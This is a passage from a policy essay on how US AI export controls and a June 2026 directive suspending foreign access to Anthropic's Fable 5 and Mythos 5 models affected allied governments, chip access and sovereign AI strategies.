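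Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). Britain had built the best-funded institute of its kind, but it needed American permission to do some of its most valuable work. Security incidents probably prompted the request, and lobbying probably led to the reversal.

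### The United Nations and China

Chatham House points out that Trump's administration prefers agreements with one country at a time to decisions by large international bodies. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against, arguing that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate.

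Washington therefore went into the first Global Dialogue, in July 2026, openly opposed to UN leadership on AI, and its position hadn't softened by September. On a visit to the UN that month, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "single set of global principles and standards", and Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", Business Standard reports. Burnham plans to make AI the main focus of Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies, so the two governments are likely to disagree about this again.

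In the same week, Trump agreed to talks with China. After he met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue between the two governments. Washington calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and Beijing calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November, but neither government appears to have published an account of it.

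Biden administration officials also met Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Trump therefore differ more over international bodies than over whether to talk to China.

### Which allied changes followed Washington's

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris. Jackson (2025), in *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*, treated the change as part of a British alignment with American policy, although the British government had denied that its refusal to sign the Paris statement was linked to Washington.

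Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee in a letter that the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech (Kyle, 2025). He didn't mention the United States, but this proves little, since a minister hoping for good relations with Trump would have been unlikely to admit copying him.

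The institute's work is better evidence. It was testing models for cyber, chemical and biological dangers by May 2024, before Kyle or Trump took office. After the renaming, it continued to study how people might lose control of AI, and by February 2026 a project it started had raised £27 million for alignment research. Britain also dropped "safety" from its institute's name almost four months before the United States did.

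The main change was that the institute would no longer cover bias. According to Jackson, its original purpose had included social harms such as bias and misinformation. Britain made the change three weeks after Trump attacked "engineered social agendas" in AI. The focus on security was mostly British in origin, but Washington probably had some influence on the timing and on the decision to disown work on bias.

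The same comparison of timing and domestic causes can be applied to other allied decisions.

| Allied decision | Earlier American move | Possible cause at home | Best reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU plans to withdraw its AI liability bill, February 2025 | Vance's speech the same week | No prospect of agreement on the bill; pressure to cut red tape | Mostly domestic |
| Network drops "safety" from its name, December 2025 | US institute drops the word in June | Members want to focus on measurement | Probably influenced by Washington |
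| UK and Australian institutes agree to cooperate, May 2026 | None that clearly explains it; the ban on foreign access came in June | Shared interest in better tests | Probably domestic |
| UK and Germany issue a joint statement on AI safety, June 2026 | Ban on foreign access 18 days earlier | Shared interest in managing risks | Uncertain |

The agreements with Australia and Germany give Britain partners whose cooperation doesn't depend on Trump, but neither country can replace American developers as a source of frontier models. Australia's institute still has "safety" in its name, which shows that allies can keep working with the US without adopting its terminology.

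## Case record: allied access to American chips and models

Allies have not had secure access to American AI under either Biden or Trump. Biden's administration capped chip sales to most of the world, including 19 of NATO's 32 members, but it published its criteria and gave four months' notice. Trump's administration dropped the caps and made generous deals with some governments. One evening in June 2026, it ordered an American company to cut off all foreign users from two of its newest models.

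### Biden's three tiers

A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on where companies could build up AI computing power. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the diffusion rule, required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country, but exempted or favored some buyers based on their location. Officials wanted the large clusters that train frontier models to stay in places where China was unlikely to get hold of them.

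Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* counts about 120 countries subject to caps. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* gives the caps in Nvidia H100 chips.

| Tier | Destinations | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 partners | No license, if the buyer certifies that it meets certain conditions |
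| Middle | About 120 countries | Up to 1,700 H100s per buyer without a license; beyond that, 50,000 per country, or 100,000 if its government reached an agreement with Washington; up to 320,000 for companies that met strict security requirements |
| Bottom | China, Russia, other countries under US arms embargoes, and Macau | Existing strict limits stayed in place |

The country caps covered 2025 to 2027. Running at 40 percent of capacity, 50,000 H100s would take about 58 days to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold above which Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report a model. A country could therefore have done a training run that large under the cap, but only if one developer got nearly all the chips.

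The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) lists the 18 partners: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and 11 countries in western and northern Europe. Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states were in the middle tier, along with Israel, Singapore, the Philippines and the Gulf states. In all, 17 of the European Union's 27 members were outside the top tier. Because the exemption also depended on where a company had its headquarters, a Polish cloud company couldn't have used it even for a data center in Germany.

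Biden's rule also required a license to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. But it placed no new restrictions on people who used those models through an app or an API, a connection that lets software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. A bank in Warsaw, for example, could still have used the best American model without trouble, even though it would have had trouble buying 60,000 chips.

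### Deals in place of tiers

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The bureau promised a replacement.

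Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia the same day and went on to the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where the US and Emirati governments agreed on a data center campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Reuters reported a preliminary understanding that the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, ten times the basic allocation that Biden's rule had given a middle-tier country to cover three years. The first big approvals were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

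The general replacement for Biden's rule took much longer. Axios' *Draft AI chip regulations clash with the White House* (2026) describes a 129-page draft, the bureau's sixth, that would have required foreign buyers to get licenses. A White House official said the draft did not reflect Trump's views, and Axios reported that Trump saw chip exports as a bargaining tool in talks with individual countries. The administration withdrew the draft on March 13, 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Three days later, the Commerce Department invited groups of American companies to propose packages of chips, data centers and models for sale abroad, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026). This American AI Exports Program is meant to spread American technology by helping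 companies sell it, whereas Biden's rule mainly rationed it.

Biden's rule meanwhile remained in the regulations, unenforced, for 18 months. It had absorbed an older requirement that companies headquartered in China get a license for advanced chips wherever they operated. When the bureau stopped enforcing the rule, exporters no longer knew whether the older requirement still applied. The bureau eventually issued guidance confirming that it did, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes.

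The administration finally repealed the diffusion rule in November 2026, in the same document that restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centers. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) says the new rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is American-owned and the supplier meets reporting requirements. Eighteen months earlier, Trump's officials had criticized Biden for putting friendly countries in a second tier, and the new rule created a smaller second tier.

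Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that the four Southeast Asian countries were on the list because they had become hubs for chips that Chinese developers bought or rented. According to the White House, servers in Thailand helped train Kimi K3, the Chinese model that British and American testers examined in July. Fedasiuk was less sure why Brazil was on the list.

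Singapore's government replied that it did not condone companies using their link with Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). It also began asking Washington how Singaporean companies could get "trusted access" (The Business Times, *Singapore to ‘carefully’ study new US advanced semiconductor export controls*).

The UAE was in the same tier as Singapore under Biden, but it now has much easier access to American chips than Singapore does. Since July 2026, the bureau has reviewed most chip exports to the UAE with a presumption of approval, and some listed Emirati buyers need no license. The difference may partly reflect how well each country guards against diversion, but the UAE also negotiated a deal with Trump.

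### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It was a more heavily safeguarded relative of Mythos 5, a model with powerful hacking abilities.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early June | Anthropic offers the EU access to Mythos after weeks of talks |
| June 12 | Commerce Department orders Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5; the company disables both for everyone |
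| Mid-June | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick proposes privileged access for "trusted partners" at the G7 summit in France |
| June 26 | Government lets Anthropic reopen Mythos 5 to selected US companies and agencies |
| June 30 | Commerce Department lifts the directive |
| July 1 | Fable 5 is available worldwide again; Anthropic discusses wider access to Mythos with the government |

The government believed that someone had found a way around the safeguards meant to stop Fable 5 from helping hackers. Its directive to suspend access covered foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company received the directive at 5:21 p.m. and couldn't easily check the nationality of hundreds of millions of users that evening. It said it had to switch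 the models off for all customers to be sure of complying.

The administration reportedly refused a British request for an exemption. *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), an article in the conservative magazine Human Events, relays a report that the refusal extended to all the G7 allies. Both accounts are second-hand, but they fit the directive's wording, which made no exception for friendly countries.

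### A disputed power

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an essay from the British defense think tank RUSI, reports that the government justified the directive by referring to "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. The phrase comes from the 2018 export control statute, under which officials can restrict such technologies but are expected to identify each one through a process that includes public notice and comment. They could not have completed that process in the three days after Fable 5's release. The government could answer that the Commerce Department has long told individual companies by letter that they need a license, and that an emergency leaves no time for public comment.

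Using a model over the internet may not count as an export, because the user receives answers while the weights stay in the developer's data center. The Commerce Department had advised cloud companies that renting out computing capacity was not an export because the provider sent the customer no technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Biden's rule similarly did not restrict apps and APIs. But the government has a better argument about Anthropic's foreign employees, because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, and some employees might see the weights or the methods behind them.

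No court settled the question, because Anthropic complied and the directive lasted only 18 days. The November rule on data centers raises a closely related question. The department had asked Congress for explicit power over remote use of chips. The House passed a bill in January 2026, but it has not become law, and the administration went ahead with the rule without it.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation and advised developers and their customers to consider checking users' nationality. The directive lasted less than three weeks, but such checks can leave companies with lasting compliance costs.

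### What allies lost

Many allied governments were already using Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, a version of Hendrix's essay. The ban stopped them from using the newest version, while attackers could keep using other tools. But the ability that made Mythos valuable to those defenders also made it dangerous, so the extent of the allies' loss also helps explain why Washington was worried.

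Foreign companies that had built Fable 5 into their products had to switch to another model at once. American companies at first had to do the same, so the directive gave them no advantage. But from June 26, Anthropic could again supply Mythos 5 to selected organizations, all of them American. For at least four days, an approved American company could search its software for flaws with a model that an allied competitor couldn't use. No government or company seems to have published an estimate of the total cost.

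The directive deprived regulators of a source of evidence. UK AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but the directive's wording made no exception for British government testers. The EU lost the access to Mythos that Anthropic had offered days earlier. The EU's AI Act lets its AI Office require access to general-purpose models to evaluate them, so if the US repeated the ban, a company could face a European demand for access that American law forbade it to meet.

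### Control or volatility?

The administration had a serious case for controlling models as well as chips. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, points out that chip controls have achieved less than Washington hoped because China found other ways to get computing power and train capable models. China had also reportedly obtained access to Mythos. If a model can help break into a power grid, controlling only the hardware that trained it does little good. A letter also takes effect within hours, while an agency may need months to write a rule.

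The ban was nonetheless poorly matched to the danger. If Fable 5's safeguards had failed, an American criminal could have exploited the failure as easily as a foreign criminal, and a hostile government could have used an American's account. The US government probably banned foreigners because export law was the legal authority it had.

Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same minor flaws without anyone bypassing their safeguards, and that applying this standard to everyone would stop almost all new releases. The company had a commercial interest in this argument, but it also said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a clear process set out in statute. Rasser (2026) likewise wants a middle course in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Officials could, for example, first ask a company to fix a flaw, or restrict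 only the feature that causes concern.

Chatham House criticized the policy's volatility, saying it confused markets and discouraged investors. A government should lift a restriction once the danger has passed, but allies had no published criteria for predicting either the ban or its end. They also learned that the United States would cut off their access, a risk it refuses to accept itself. In NSPM-11, issued a week before the ban, Trump had told agencies to make sure that no supplier could switch off an AI system the military depended on.

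Lifting a restriction may not restore allies' trust. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, compares the model ban with Edward Snowden's 2013 leaks about American surveillance, which happened while Kerry was acting commerce secretary. The Obama administration declassified documents and added safeguards, but European courts still struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States. The damage may fade faster this time, because the model ban lasted only 18 days and the surveillance had gone on for years.

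It could also continue, because Washington kept much of its control after lifting the directive. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on July 5 that Washington was still deciding which NATO allies could use the models best at hacking. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a reposted CNBC report, says Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made such choices themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve companies' releases.

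### How allies responded

European politicians reacted strongly. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament who used to work for Meta, said Europe couldn't keep relying on access that a foreign government could switch off overnight. But allies had set aside most of the money for their own AI before the ban.

| Ally | Its own models and computing | Known cost or capacity | Dealings with Washington |
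|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Companies including BAE Systems and Babcock plan a "fully sovereign frontier AI model" | No published cost for the model; the Isambard-AI supercomputer cost £225 million and has 5,448 AI chips | In Pax Silica; asks for access case by case |
| European Union | A Technological Sovereignty Package and large public-private data centers | €20 billion fund for up to five sites of about 100,000 chips each | Negotiates with Anthropic and Washington |
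| Japan | Subsidies for domestic chips and AI | More than ¥10 trillion by fiscal 2030, for both | In Pax Silica |
| Canada | Public and commercial computing, and support for the developer Cohere | C$2 billion program | Took part in G7 talks on access |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | The Falcon and ALLaM models; large data centers | Five-gigawatt campus planned in the UAE | Direct deals with Trump; the UAE is in Pax Silica |

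These amounts aren't directly comparable, because Japan's covers chip factories as well as AI and the EU's fund is meant to attract private money, but they do show how the strategies differ. The Gulf states are paying for American chips and welcoming American companies, while the EU wants more technology of its own. Japan and Britain are doing some of both. Even the European data centers will probably run mostly on American-designed chips, so they would protect Europe much better against a ban on models than against a ban on hardware.

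Pax Silica is a US-led declaration whose members agree to cooperate on securing the supply chains behind AI, including minerals, chips and data centers. Japan, Britain and Singapore joined in December 2025, and the UAE joined in January 2026. Kerry counts 24 member governments. Membership may help a country get US officials to listen to its concerns, but it doesn't guarantee supply. Singapore had been a member for 11 months when the Commerce Department imposed its new license requirement.

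Lutnick's "trusted partners" idea would offer more, because countries on the list would get the latest models early. CEPA warns that Washington could withdraw this access at will, so allies would compete to stay in favor. Countries left off the list might turn elsewhere. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI program already builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone can download. A foreign government can't disable a model that has already been downloaded, though it can stop its companies from releasing newer ones.

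### Build or bargain?

According to Kerry, about 46 countries are publicly funding some 135 AI projects meant to reduce dependence. Few, if any, are likely to produce a model that matches the best American ones. Leicht, a policy analyst who advises middle powers to import frontier AI, argues that every country except the United States and China is already too far behind in money, energy, chips and talent. He says even the most ambitious projects elsewhere would at best reach the computing capacity that America had a year earlier.

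Leicht worries most that a national project can fail slowly. A government that has spent hundreds of millions on a domestic developer will be reluctant to admit failure and may instead make its ministries and companies use a worse product. He would rather see countries sign long-term, government-backed agreements with several American developers and offer sites for data centers in return.

He has an interest in this argument, since he co-wrote a report on how the United States could promote AI exports to its allies. But Kerry reaches a similar conclusion about independence, citing a joint report by American and European think tanks which found that no country, not even the United States or China, can develop AI entirely alone.

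Since 2025, allies have found it hard to bargain for a reliable supply of American chips and models. Washington overrode Anthropic's offer to the EU within days, so an agreement with a company isn't enough. Agreements with the president haven't been much safer. The United States suspended its technology agreement with Britain after three months, partly over food standards. RUSI reports that Microsoft has promised European customers it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend services. That could help in a long dispute, but a court might take longer than 18 days to hear the arguments. A longer contract doesn't solve this credible commitment problem.

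Allies would have a better chance of keeping access if Washington also lost something by breaking a promise. The Netherlands and Japan make machines that chip factories need, and Washington wants both countries to restrict sales to China. In return, they could ask for guaranteed access. American developers also want foreign customers and will lobby against bans that drive them away. Neither kind of pressure prevented the June directive, though pressure from developers may have helped to end it.

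A backup is also worth more for some uses than others. Suppose an American model is worth $100 million a year to a government, and a weaker domestic one would provide 60 percent of that value for $10 million a year. In an 18-day outage, the backup would save about $3 million, so it wouldn't pay for itself even if one happened every year. In a year-long ban it would save $60 million, so it would be worthwhile if the chance of such a ban were above one in six a year. For a hospital network under attack, most of the damage could happen within a few days without protection, so a backup might be worth paying for even if long bans are unlikely.

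Most allies would therefore do better to import frontier models for ordinary use, buy from several suppliers, and keep a weaker system as a fallback for defense and essential services. Leicht suggests that European countries could share one fallback, such as a model from the French developer Mistral. Trying to match the American frontier in every country would cost far more and probably fail.

### Would another president have acted differently?

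Policy on chip exports probably depends less on the president than allies might hope. Both presidents feared that China would get restricted chips through third countries, and both required licenses for exports to some friendly countries. Members of both parties in Congress want tighter controls than Trump's. But different countries gained and lost under each president.

| Country | Chips under Biden's rule | Chips in December 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the June 12 order |
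|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Exempt from caps | No general license requirement | Cut off |
| Poland | Capped | No general license requirement | Cut off |
| UAE | Capped | License usually required, with approval presumed | Cut off |
| Singapore | Capped | License required, except for American-owned companies | Cut off |

Poland and the UAE have better access to American chips than they would have had under Biden's export rule. Britain was in the rule's top tier and gained little from its withdrawal. It lost access to the American models in June, along with everyone else.

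Biden also used access as leverage. His rule offered to double a country's cap if its government gave Washington security assurances. Trump has asked for a wider range of things, including money. He allowed sales of H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in exchange for 25 percent of the revenue, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*. Allies can prepare for a security requirement more easily than for demands that may change with the president's wishes.

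It is harder to say what another president would have done about the models. Biden's officials chose not to restrict foreign use of American models, but they never had to deal with one as good at hacking as Mythos. A Democrat facing the same warning might also have suspended Fable 5. But the Trump administration's quarrel with Anthropic and the reported warning from Amazon's chief executive make it less likely that every administration would have chosen the same remedy. Biden's government gave chip exporters 120 days to comply with its rule and relied on voluntary testing for models. A president who took that approach would probably have asked Anthropic to fix the problem before banning customers in allied countries.
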